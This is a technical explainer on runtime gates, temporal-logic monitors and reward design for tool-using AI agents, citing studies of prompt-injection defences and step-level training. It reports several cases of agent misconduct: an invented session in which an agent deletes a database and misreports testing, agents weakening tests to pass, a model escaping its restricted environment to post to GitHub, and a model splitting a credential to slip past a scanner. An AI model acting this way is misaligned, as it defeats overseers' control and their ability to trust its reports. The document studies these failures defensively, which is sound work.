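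## Keeping constraints in a record outside the model

A gate that blocks untested commits must track what the agent has edited and tested. A program can do this with a small record outside the model, which it updates after every event and checks before every tool call. The rules are in the program as well as the agent's context, so the gate still applies them after compaction or a long conversation. The program also makes the same decision whenever the history is the same, which a model that approves commands may not.

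Whether an action is allowed can depend on what the agent did earlier in the run. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that selects an unreviewed version of some software and then directs live traffic to it. This is acceptable only if the agent records a review between the two steps. A fixed list of permitted actions can't distinguish runs with and without the review, because the last action is the same in both.

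### Rule B as a state machine

A state machine is a set of states and the events that cause moves between them. Rule B needs two states. The code is "tested" if the full test suite has passed since the last edit and "untested" otherwise.

| Current state | After an edit | After a full passing run | If the agent tries to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Untested | Tested | Refuse |
| Tested | Untested | Tested | Allow |

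Other events leave the state unchanged. Starting from "untested", the invented session runs as follows:

| Step | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the failing test | Untested |
| 2 | The agent edits the parser | Untested |
| 3 | The full suite passes | Tested |
| between 3 and 4 | A summary replaces the context | Tested |
| 4 | The agent runs the reset command | Tested |
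| 5 | The agent edits the parser again | Untested |
| 6 | The agent tries to commit, and the gate refuses | Untested |

The agent can then run the full suite and try again. Any tests that need the lost database will fail, which gives the user an early sign of the damage from step 4.

This machine is slightly stricter than the user's words, because it requires the suite to pass, while Rule B only requires the agent to run it. Anyone who turns a rule into a program has to make choices like this. The machine stays in "tested" after step 4, although the reset may have broken some tests. A more cautious version would return to "untested" after any command whose effects the program can't determine.

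### Writing rules in temporal logic

A drawn state machine becomes unwieldy when a rule mentions particular objects and times. Temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas about the order of events. The symbol $\square$ means "always". The expression $\varphi \;\mathsf{S}\; \psi$ means "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", and is true if $\psi$ happened at some point and $\varphi$ has held ever since. Rule B becomes

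$$\square\,\bigl(\text{commit} \rightarrow (\neg\text{edit} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{pass})\bigr).$$

Whenever the agent commits, the suite must have passed since the last edit. At step 6, the condition fails because of the edit at step 5.

Rule C is harder to write because permission to delete one thing isn't permission to delete another. Suppose that each approval also lasts ten minutes and that the user can withdraw it:

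$$\square\,\forall x\,\bigl(\text{delete}(x) \rightarrow (\neg\text{withdraw}(x) \;\mathsf{S}_{\le 10\,\text{min}}\; \text{approve}(x))\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the thing to delete, and the subscript means that the approval can be at most ten minutes old. If the user approves the deletion of a cache at 2:00, the rule gives these decisions:

| What the agent tries to do | Decision |
|---|---|
| Delete the cache at 2:05 | Allow |
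| Delete the database at 2:05 | Refuse, because the approval covers only the cache |
| Delete the cache at 2:12 | Refuse, because the approval has expired |
| Delete the cache at 2:05, after the user withdraws the approval at 2:03 | Refuse |

The formula belongs to metric first-order temporal logic, which can express elapsed time ("metric") and refer to particular objects ("first-order"). Existing programs called monitors can check such formulas against a log of events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used the monitor MonPoly to check a similar rule, under which consent to export data lasts 24 hours. On logs they wrote for the test, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

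### What a gate can't enforce

A gate can stop the agent from committing, but it can't make the agent run the tests. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that this limit applies to any monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

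To define this exactly, let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs. Then $P$ is a safety property if every unacceptable run $\sigma$ reaches a point $i$ after which nothing can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \rho:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\rho \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\rho$ is any continuation. Deleting data without permission creates such a point. Schneider's own example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which needs only a two-state machine, like rule B.

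"The agent must eventually run the tests" is not a safety property, because the agent could always run them at the next step. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where the rule can no longer be met. Stopping the agent would also guarantee that it never runs the tests. A program that can insert actions as well as block them could, for example, run the tests itself whenever the agent tries to commit.

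A deadline can turn a duty into a safety property. Schneider points out that "nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" is a safety property, while "nobody waits forever for a resource" is not. But a gate may be unable to enforce the deadline. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. If a system must make a delivery within three units of time after each request, the violation happens when the time runs out, and a monitor can't prevent time from passing. But a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three units of time after a failure, because it can refuse the login.

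The deadline is therefore the part of a duty that determines how much a gate can do. If the agent must run the tests within ten minutes of an edit, a program can only report a missed deadline. If the agent must run them before committing, the gate can block the commit until it does, but the agent doesn't have to run the tests if it never commits. When the deadline is the end of the run, a gate can help only if the software lets it refuse the agent's request to finish.

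### Two enforcement systems and a replay study

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks tool calls as the model generates them. Its rules combine five predicates (Before, After, Forall, Exists and Seq) and can refer to earlier results and to current data. One rule for a shop's customer-service agent requires the agent to identify a customer before opening that customer's order. In simplified form, for every time $t$ and order $x$,

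$$\text{open}_t(x) \rightarrow \exists t' < t:\; \text{customer}_{t'} = \text{owner}_t(x),$$

where $\text{customer}_{t'}$ is the customer whom a lookup at time $t'$ identified. Looking up one customer therefore doesn't give the agent access to another's order.

Before a call runs, a solver (a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) checks whether the run could still end with every rule satisfied. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point within the call. It lacks the access to do this with commercial models, so it has to request the whole call again.

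The wording of a rule determines what this check can stop. If a developer writes rule B as "after an edit, run the tests", Agent-C would allow the commit at step 6, because the agent could still run the tests later, and would report the missing tests only when the agent's run ended. If the developer writes "before a commit, run the tests", Agent-C would accept the outdated test run from step 3. The rule also has to require that the tested code matches the current code, for example by comparing the file fingerprints described earlier.

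Sapien, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present, works from a list of permitted sequences instead. For each task, a model writes a policy that describes the sequences of calls the agent may make, and the software refuses everything else. The language is based on regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or" and a star means "any number of times". Ignoring other actions, and writing `test` for a full passing run, rule B would be

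`(edit + test . commit*)*`

This permits any number of rounds, each consisting of either an edit or a test run followed by any number of commits.

A Sapien policy can also store the result of one call and compare it with the arguments of another. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent may send money only after listing the invoices, only to Acme and only in the invoiced amount. The model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions planted in a web page or email can't influence the policy. If the user refers to instructions elsewhere, such as a to-do list, part of the policy is left blank, and the model fills it in once the agent has fetched those instructions.

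Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs, without a live agent. One rule flags payments to anyone who doesn't appear in earlier account data:

$$\square\,\forall p\,\bigl(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known}(p)\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the person paid and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point". Five more general rules require an earlier approval for risky kinds of action, such as deletions and payments.

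| | Agent-C | Sapien | Replay of recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Kamath and colleagues | Tiffany and colleagues | Kekatos and colleagues |
| Test | 165 customer-service tasks, and 34 more with a malicious user | 97 short tasks and 108 long ones, with 1,161 possible attacks | 6,680 runs under attack and 123 harmless runs, all by GPT-4o |
| Violations | Airline runs that kept the rules rose from 70% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on short tasks and 65% on long ones | The five general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but blocked nothing |
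| Tasks lost | None overall: airline success rose from 42.0% to 43.5% with the same model | 1 to 5 of the short tasks, depending on the model, and at most 4% of the long ones | Not measured, but the rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs |
| Cost | 44% more time per task with Qwen3-32B | 24% more time per long task | Not measured for a live agent |

These results can't rank the three approaches, because each study measures something different. Agent-C's design guarantees its 100% figure for the rules as encoded, but the figure doesn't show that the encoding captures the whole written policy. Its success measure also counts a task as completed only if the agent broke no rule, which favours a system that enforces the rules. The tests with malicious users are more informative about harm. In the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the malicious user's goal in 29% of runs without Agent-C and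 in none with it.

In Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records a user's approval of an action in the history. This is a weakness because an agent that misunderstands the user, or that an attacker has hijacked, could call the tool without any real approval. For rule C, only the user should be able to create an `approve` event.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This is stricter than testing whether an agent falls for an attack. They also tested simple lists of permitted tools, which ruled out 83% to 87% of attacks on short tasks but only 32% on long ones. The extra detail in Sapien's policies therefore helped most on the long tasks, where the attacks used tools the agent needed for its legitimate work.

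In the replay study, the five general rules flagged so many harmless runs largely because the AgentDojo recordings used for the table contain no approvals. Each run has only one user message, so the user never gets to approve a proposed action, and a rule that requires approval flags every risky action. In τ-bench, whose policy requires agents to ask for confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything.

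The payment rule used history that the recordings do contain. It flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% when every payment was flagged, while detection of attacks fell only from 79% to 70%. But an attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line that looked like account data. The monitor then accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to trust only the results of the agent's lookups. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule detected as many attacks as before.

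### When the record itself is wrong

An error in the record can also make a gate block legitimate work. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) studied this with simulated projects of 5 to 18 steps. Some steps depend on others, and the user requests steps out of order and changes the plan partway through. A model turns the plan into a graph of steps and prerequisites, and a program marks a step as done only when it has evidence that the agent completed that step.

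The researchers varied how strongly this information influenced the agent. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B completed a ten-step project without a mistake.

| What the agent receives | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction at each turn, based on the graph | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, and a gate that refuses violations | 98% | 95% |

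The gate did best, but its remaining errors often came from the graph. Across all tests of this model with the gate, the agent failed to carry out 68 steps it should have, and in 35 of these the graph wrongly marked the step as blocked. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the record, about two errors per project reduced success from 98% to 41%.

The program also has to match each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, the program still matched about 98% of them correctly, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. A project contains dozens of requests, and one mismatch can make the project fail.

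A gate can do more harm than good when its decisions depend on interpreting ordinary language. In a separate test, PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise when something in a text means it should act. A smaller model succeeded 63% of the time using only the conversation, but 55% of the time when a gate enforced the program's interpretation. The gate refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, and 17 of those were correct.

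A program can usually identify the events that Rule B depends on, but it will refuse a legitimate commit if it doesn't recognise `make check` as the full test suite, and allow an untested commit if it doesn't recognise a shell command as an edit. Comparing fingerprints of the files can catch the missed edit. For the missed test run, the agent needs a way to ask the user for help, because repeating the same command won't change the program's decision.

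The agent also needs immediate notice when the gate refuses an action. With the smaller model, 70 of 86 replies containing a refused action read as if the agent had completed the work. When the software reported the refusal in the same turn, none of 89 replies did.

### Who writes the rules

Developers can write the rules by hand, as Kamath and colleagues did for their main tests, but this takes skill. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into Agent-C's language. The translated rules included some unnecessary checks but, with a small model as the agent, gave the same results as the handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but it is only one test on one policy.

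Sapien's model has a harder task because it must write each policy before the agent's findings are available. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On long tasks, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On short tasks, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one, often because the refused call was the only way to complete the task.

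Zhu and Wang require the user or a trusted service to approve the structured version of a task before the software enforces it. For rule B, the software could show the user "Block commits unless the full suite has passed since the last edit." The user could object that the suite only has to run, not pass. Zhu and Wang also tie each authorisation to a specific version of the rules. If a relevant rule changes, the agent has to stop until the software checks its plan again, so it can't continue under a permission that the user has withdrawn.

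Approving a rule's wording doesn't settle what its vague terms mean. Rule C protects "data", but the user may not care about a temporary file or a cache that the project can rebuild, so someone has to decide which files and databases count. In Sapien, a policy can use a model to check some things, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker might trick the model into wrongly accepting the summary, but the email could still go only to a recipient that the policy permits.

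Of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out, 82% on short tasks and 84% on long ones depended on such questions of meaning. If the user's request is vague, such as "handle my inbox", the policy has to permit a wide range of actions.

### Shell commands and actions outside the record

The formula for rule C would block step 4 only if the program recorded the reset command as `delete(database)`. Tiffany and colleagues note that a tool's arguments show its effect when the tool sends money, but not when it runs arbitrary code. In their long tasks, they turned off a tool that runs Python code and required Sapien's policies to restrict which shell commands the agent could use. Few coding agents could do their work under such limits.

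A gate could refuse every unfamiliar command until the user approves it, but users would again face a stream of requests, which they tend to accept without reading. Another option is to run the command in a copy of the environment first, as Wu and colleagues' Caper does, and enter its effects in the record. The record would then show the database's deletion before the original was affected, and the gate could apply rule C.

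A record also omits changes that don't pass through the agent's monitored tools. If the user edits the parser in another program after the tests pass, the state machine for rule B will still be in the "tested" state. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data its tools use. Zhu and Wang's guarantees likewise cover only effects that pass through their checkpoint. Comparing file fingerprints at the commit would detect the user's edit, but not a change in a remote service that the tests depend on.

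The agent's final message isn't a tool call either, so a gate on tool calls can't stop the false report at step 7. In the Sapien study, one attack on the short tasks only requires the agent to output a particular sentence, and it accounted for 36% of the attacks that the policies failed to rule out. The software could instead add a line from its own record to the agent's report, such as "Last full test run: step 3, before the latest edit," so the user could see that the claim was out of date.

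## Training agents on these labels

A gate must block a bad action every time the agent proposes it, and each block can delay the task or make it fail. Training on step labels is meant to make the agent propose fewer such actions. Developers can use the labels to choose which recorded runs a model should imitate or to set rewards for single steps. They can also withhold the reward for a finished run in which the agent broke a serious rule.

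### Choosing which runs to imitate

Open coding agents usually learn from a stronger model, called the teacher. The teacher attempts many programming tasks, and the developers keep the runs whose final code passes the tests. A smaller model, the student, then learns to reproduce every message and tool call in those runs, including the bad steps. If the invented session had ended with passing tests, the student would have been trained to reproduce its reset command.

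*Quality, Not Just Outcome* ranks passing runs by their structure, without a model judge. A run scores higher if the agent narrows its attention to fewer files, follows the plan in its preceding thought, and makes its first clean edit between 20% and 50% of the way through. Repeating a failing command lowers the score. The researchers trained the same model on three sets of 1,024 passing runs: the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked and a random selection. The highest-ranked set produced the best agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. This is close to the comparison that *AgentLens* called for, and the result favours selecting runs by process. However, the score ignores permissions, so a tidy run that breaks rule A can rank as high as one that keeps it.

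*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) judges how an agent reached its fix by using the reference patch, the code changes that the project's own developers made to solve the same problem. Showing the patch to the teacher would let it jump to the right file for no visible reason, and the student would learn to guess. The method therefore turns the patch into a graph of what an agent would have to find out or produce on the way:

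1. One model proposes facts and milestones that lead to the patch, such as the function that causes the error or a script that reproduces it. It pairs each item with an action that would establish it, such as searching the code or running a test.
2. A second model removes items whose action would make sense only to someone who had seen the patch. The software then links the remaining items by their prerequisites. A typical problem has 18 items.
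3. The teacher, which never sees the patch, writes several possible continuations of ten steps. The software can rewrite one step to steer a continuation towards the next item, but it rejects a rewrite that names files or makes claims the record doesn't yet support.
4. Among the continuations that make enough progress, the software picks the shortest, keeps its first half and repeats the process from there.
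5. If the final code fails the tests, the software discards the run.

An item is available once the agent has established all its prerequisites. The progress made at step $t$ is

$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{\text{items newly established at step } t}{\text{items available before step } t},$$

or zero if any of the new items wasn't yet available. If four items are available and the agent establishes one, the step scores 0.25. An edit made before the agent has found the cause of the error scores 0, even if the edit is correct.

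The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified for a student with 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass the tests | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| Patch-guided runs, equal in number | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| All patch-guided runs | 50.4% | $0.78 |

Only 2.8 of the 10.8 points of improvement remain when the amount of data is equal, although the paper attributes the improvement to better runs rather than more of them. This gain is probably real, since it appeared in all eight combinations of student, teacher and test collection, though it was as low as 0.6 points. Most of the rest comes from problems that the teacher couldn't solve unaided. With filtering by tests alone, 70% of the problems contributed nothing because the teacher never passed. Using the same computing time for four times as many extra teacher attempts didn't close the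 gap, so the patch supplies examples that are hard to get otherwise.

The graph measures investigation and has no category for harm. The reset command in the invented session would score zero, the same as rereading a file, because it would establish no items. The preference for short runs might remove the command, but only because the command is unnecessary.

### Combining step scores into one reward

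In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If a judge has labelled every step of an attempt, the developer must decide how to combine the labels into a score for that attempt.

Suppose a run has ten steps labelled +1 and one destructive step labelled −1. The sum is 9. The average is $9/11 \approx 0.82$, which is a high mark for a run that destroyed something, and in a run with 99 good steps the same act would leave an average of 0.98. The minimum is −1 at any length. A hard gate instead gives

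$$R = (1 - C)\,Y,$$

where $Y$ is the reward for the result and $C$ is 1 if the agent committed a serious violation and 0 if it didn't.

The next table applies these rules to the invented session, using the labels that judge each step on its own. It assumes the parser ends up working, so $Y = 1$. In the careful version, the agent asks before the reset, the user refuses, and the agent retests before it commits.

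| Run | Sum | Average | Minimum | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good steps and one destructive step | 9 | 0.82 | −1 | 0 |
| Invented session (four +1, three −1) | 1 | 0.14 | −1 | 0 |
| Invented session with ten extra file reads marked +1 | 11 | 0.65 | −1 | 0 |
| Careful version (eight steps, all +1) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Summing the step scores ranks the session that deleted the database and then read ten unnecessary files above the careful one. Averaging ranks those two correctly but still rewards padding, since the extra reads raise the faulty session from 0.14 to 0.65. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct, as Lightman and colleagues did in mathematics, penalizes length instead. A run of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, scores only 0.37, so long tasks score low even when nothing has gone wrong.

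The minimum and the gate can't be diluted, but they discard information. After step 4, the minimum is already −1, so the agent loses nothing more by skipping the tests and misreporting them. Because −1 can also mean an unproductive step, a minimum over all labels would give a failed search the same score as a deleted database. A gate works better if only a short list of serious violations triggers it and a graded score handles ordinary mistakes.

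The gate can also leave training with nothing to learn from. Most of the studies in this section use group-relative training, in which the model attempts the same task $n$ times. Each attempt gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_n)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_n)},$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt triggers the gate, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

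A developer can combine several kinds of score. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that plans and runs several tool calls in parallel. They average the step scores, which measure only whether each message has the required format, so one formatting error has little effect. The score for each phase of the work depends on a plan that the agent writes itself, so they multiply it by the score for the final answer to avoid rewarding neat plans that don't lead to a good answer.

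They also compute a separate advantage for each kind of score and add these with fixed weights. Suppose result scores differ by 1 point between attempts and format scores by only 0.1. If the developer adds the scores first, format will hardly affect training. Separate advantages put both on the same scale, so the weights determine how much each matters. The drawback is that a trivial difference between attempts can become a strong signal if it is the only difference in that kind of score.

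### Penalising bad actions along the way

A score for the whole run doesn't identify which action caused a loss. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for the result and adds a second signal for individual actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules. It attaches a penalty to an action that breaks a rule, for example by deleting something important, and a credit to an action that fulfils an outstanding obligation, such as a required check.

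They tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent works through real shell commands in an isolated environment. The model had 4 billion parameters.

| | Reward for the result only | With penalties for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |

The agent did more useful work while causing less harm, so it hadn't simply learned to do nothing. The difference in completed tasks is within the variation between training runs. Both completion figures are very low, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that can solve these tasks would keep its success rate. On simpler simulated tasks, which the model could solve, success stayed high and violations fell to nearly zero.

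Task success fell to zero in every training run that used penalties without a reward for results, because the safest way to avoid penalties is not to act. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap, and advise developers to "penalize *commission*, never omission". Their advice concerns penalties for failing to make progress, so it doesn't rule out training on the omissions defined in an earlier section. They do penalise an action that comes before its required check. For rule B, the penalty belongs on the commit, where the −1 for the missing tests also goes.

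### Making the reward depend on the state

*Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies a hard gate to changes in the environment. The agent is a tutor that manages a student's files, practice records and learning profile. In one example, a student asks for an explanation of conditional probability. The agent saves an accurate handout but also logs a learning event, which updates the student's profile as if the student had done some work.

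Before training, the agent's content was acceptable in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%), but only 92 trials (51.1%) also passed all the checks on the state and the order of work. A judge that read only the teaching material would have missed the failures in the 77 trials where the content was acceptable but a check failed.

During training, the software saves the state before the run and after every tool call. It then computes

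$$R = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J).$$

- $T$ is the share of required effects that the agent achieved, such as saving a valid file in the right place.
- $P$ is the share of procedural rules it followed, such as asking about the student's goals before writing a study plan.
- $J$ is a model judge's score for the content, based on the saved files and tool results and not on what the agent claims to have done.
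- $C$ is 1 if the agent committed a critical violation, such as changing a protected file or recording progress without evidence.

If the agent achieves every effect, follows half the rules and gets 0.8 for content, its reward is $0.35 + 0.175 + 0.24 = 0.765$. If it also changes a protected file, the reward is zero. Some profile updates happen automatically when the agent logs an event, so the software identifies changes the system would have made anyway and doesn't penalize the agent for those that are permitted.

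The researchers trained the agent on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 60 others, with three trials each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed everything | 92 of 180 | 145 of 180 |
| Content acceptable | 169 of 180 | 168 of 179 |
| Failed a required state check | 63 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Caused a forbidden side effect | 84 of 180 | 18 of 180 |

The content score stayed the same, so the improvement came almost entirely from what the agent changed and when. Much of the improvement came from making fewer unnecessary changes. On explanation tasks, where the agent should usually leave the profile alone, full success rose from 13 to 30 out of 30. When the agent had to diagnose a student's mistake, read earlier records and then update only certain fields, it succeeded in 12 of 30 trials both before and after training. On two small groups of tasks that required the agent to change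 preferences or reminders, success fell from 6 of 6 to 4 of 6.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the diagnosis tasks didn't improve because every action in a run receives the same advantage. That would make it easier for training to suppress writing in general than to teach the agent to read a record before changing it. Penalties on single actions, like those in *RLVP*, might help, but they didn't test them. They also trained only one model and didn't remove parts of the reward to see which mattered.

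The test tasks were new but came from the same 11 categories as the training tasks and used the same 16 tools. The agent solved 102 of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-Bench before training and 100 afterwards. The training therefore taught the agent to look after this kind of workspace, but there is no sign yet that this transfers to other rules.

In the invented session, the deletion at step 4 would reduce this reward to zero. If the agent had avoided the deletion but still committed without testing, it would lose only part of $P$. A developer who considers rule B essential would have to classify the untested commit as a critical violation too.

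### Scoring actions that never run

A judge can also score an action without running it. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, use this to train agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Live websites are slow, so the method separates using the browser from learning:

1. The agent attempts tasks on live websites, and the software records the situation at each step.
2. For each recorded situation, the agent proposes several new actions. None of them runs.
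3. A judge model receives the task, the earlier actions, the proposed action and a screenshot that marks where the agent would click. It gives the proposal a 1 if the action would advance the task and a 0 if it wouldn't.
4. Training makes the approved proposals more likely than the others, and the improved agent starts again at the first step.

Over ten rounds of training with rewards from a judge that scored each step, a 4-billion-parameter agent's success on WebVoyager, a collection of web tasks, rose from 27.5% to 42.4%. Rewarding only actions that matched those in the agent's own successful runs reached 34.7%. The judge-based reward did better mainly because it could also use steps from failed runs. When both methods used only successful runs, it was just two points ahead. On Online Mind2Web, the matching method was slightly better, 29.9% to 28.8%.

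There is also a safety argument for judging steps by foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later. An agent might learn to weaken a test early in a run because its code then passes at the end. MONA, a method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes this incentive. It rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be and doesn't pass later rewards back. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $f_t$ is the overseer's assessment of step $t$, the two methods favour actions with a high value of

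$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{k \ge t} r_k\right], \qquad \text{MONA: } f_t.$$

Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from weakening a test unless the overseer approves. It therefore has no incentive to learn a plan whose early steps the overseer would reject, no matter how much reward the plan would bring later.

Like MONA, *PRO-CUA* rewards a proposal for its expected usefulness, regardless of what happens later, although its purpose is to save time in the browser. But MONA's protection is limited by the overseer's foresight, and one of the judges in *PRO-CUA* is a model of the same size as the smaller agent. Such a judge could approve the first step of a harmful plan because it doesn't foresee where the plan leads.

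Scoring an action before execution can't account for anything that only the action would reveal. A button marked "Continue" might open another page or place an order. The page may have changed since the screenshot. In the invented session, a judge who saw only `make reset` might give it +1 for restoring a clean environment, and training would then make the command more likely. Running shell commands in a disposable copy, as Caper does, would show the judge their local effects but would take more computing time.

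Scoring proposed actions without executing them makes it possible to penalise destructive ones without causing damage. The agent can still cause damage when it collects the situations to learn from, because it does this by acting on live websites.

### Training an agent to remember instructions

All these methods teach an agent how to act under the rules it has been given, but it may stop following them over a long session. In its July 2026 account of a model for very long tasks, OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

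OpenAI gave no figures for this effect and didn't describe the training. It also introduced new tests, monitoring and user controls in the same period, so outsiders can't tell how much the memory training contributed. The claim is plausible, since an agent can't deliberately follow an instruction it has lost. However, *StateWise* found that training a small model to record rule changes made it follow revoked rules more often, so a reward for reciting instructions isn't enough. The reward should depend on whether the agent's later actions follow those instructions.

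One incident in the same account may have had little to do with memory. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public competition it was working on told participants to submit theirs to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then submitted its results to GitHub. At least part of the problem was which instruction took priority, and better recall alone wouldn't resolve that.

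### Whether outcome rewards are enough

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that step rewards compensate for poor training on outcomes. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 if a run passed every final test and 0 otherwise. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, the model completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones. This result topped the public leaderboard in February 2026 and was more than 50 points higher than the same model's result before training.

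Their explanation starts from the group-relative method. The model learns from a task only if its attempts include both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group of $n$ attempts is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts and an 81% chance in 32. Researchers who used small groups of attempts therefore got little from hard tasks and concluded that they needed rewards for partial progress. Pu and colleagues used more attempts per task. They also limited how far training could move the model from its starting point, to keep it from settling too early on a narrow set of behaviors.

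They object that step rewards are only a proxy for success, and that training pushes the agent towards whatever the proxy measures. This is a serious objection to rewards for progress, and the AppWorld result shows that an agent can become highly capable without them. But final tests are proxies too. In the data for *From Patches to Trajectories*, about 8% to 9% of the runs that passed the tests had used up all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally.

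The result is also weaker evidence about oversight than it seems, because AppWorld's final tests inspect the state of the apps and, according to Wang and colleagues, cover unintended side effects. An agent that completed its task but deleted something else could therefore fail. This outcome reward already includes much of what a state check would catch, so a developer who tested only whether the parser works would be training on a different signal.

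An agent can't learn rule B from even a perfect check of the final state, because tested and untested commits can leave the same files. In Li and Shi's simulated tasks, agents trained only on results learned to solve them but broke procedural rules in nearly every run. Once every attempt succeeds, the outcome reward also stops providing a training signal, even if the agent acted differently in each attempt. Outcome rewards may be enough to make an agent capable, but it won't reliably learn a rule that doesn't affect its score.

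Making 32 attempts at a task is reasonable when the software can reset the environment, but not when each attempt involves a phone call to a real person, as it would for the kind of agent Li and Shi have in mind.

### Empty rituals and mistaken judges

An agent rewarded for checking its work may learn to check for show. It could run the full test suite after every trivial edit, or run it before a commit and ignore the failures. The closest measurement is from agents that answer questions about images. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for tool calls quickly made the agent rely on them, but its accuracy rose only modestly. Coding agents already tend to check needlessly to some extent, since Hu and colleagues found them repeating tests without changing the code.

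The reward for a test run should therefore depend on whether the agent needed to run the tests. For rule B, a program could give credit for a full run only if the code has changed since the last one. An agent could still earn extra credit by making pointless edits between tests, so the credit should apply at most once per commit. A simpler design gives no credit for testing and only penalises untested commits. Li and Shi found the credits useful for getting an agent to comply initially, but reduced the extra rewards and penalties once it did.

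A judge's mistakes also matter more in training than in an ordinary evaluation, where each mistake mislabels one run. During training, the agent produces thousands of attempts, and any behaviour the judge wrongly approves becomes more common. Suppose half of an agent's attempts skip the required tests and the judge doesn't notice. If the judge also prefers shorter runs, the attempts without tests will score higher, and the agent will learn to skip the tests. This risk is realistic because there is evidence that model judges overlook omissions, and the judges in AgentProcessBench tend to approve too many steps.

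In *PRO-CUA*, one judge approved over 70% of proposals on average and a stricter one about 50%, but agents trained on either performed almost equally well. He et al. explain that training compares proposals with each other, so general leniency does little harm. This reassurance doesn't extend to a judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of action, because every update would then push the agent toward that kind of action.

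Developers can reduce the risk by using programs instead of model judges wherever a rule is exact, as Li and Shi do for harmful commands. Developers can also score the trained agent with a separate judge that wasn't used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the separate judge's scores stay flat, the agent is probably learning the training judge's mistakes. People should also read a sample of the highest-scoring runs, where those mistakes will be most common.

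### Penalising actions and penalising reasoning

Suppose an agent writes "I will delete the database to get a clean start" and then does so. Penalizing the deletion gives the agent a reason to keep the database. If training penalizes the sentence instead, the agent can avoid the penalty more easily, by deleting the database without writing the sentence. This does the same damage and removes evidence that a supervisor could have used.

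When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them later so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. According to OpenAI, the model stated openly in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Training against those statements might have produced a model that did the same thing without saying so, which would have removed this evidence of its intent.

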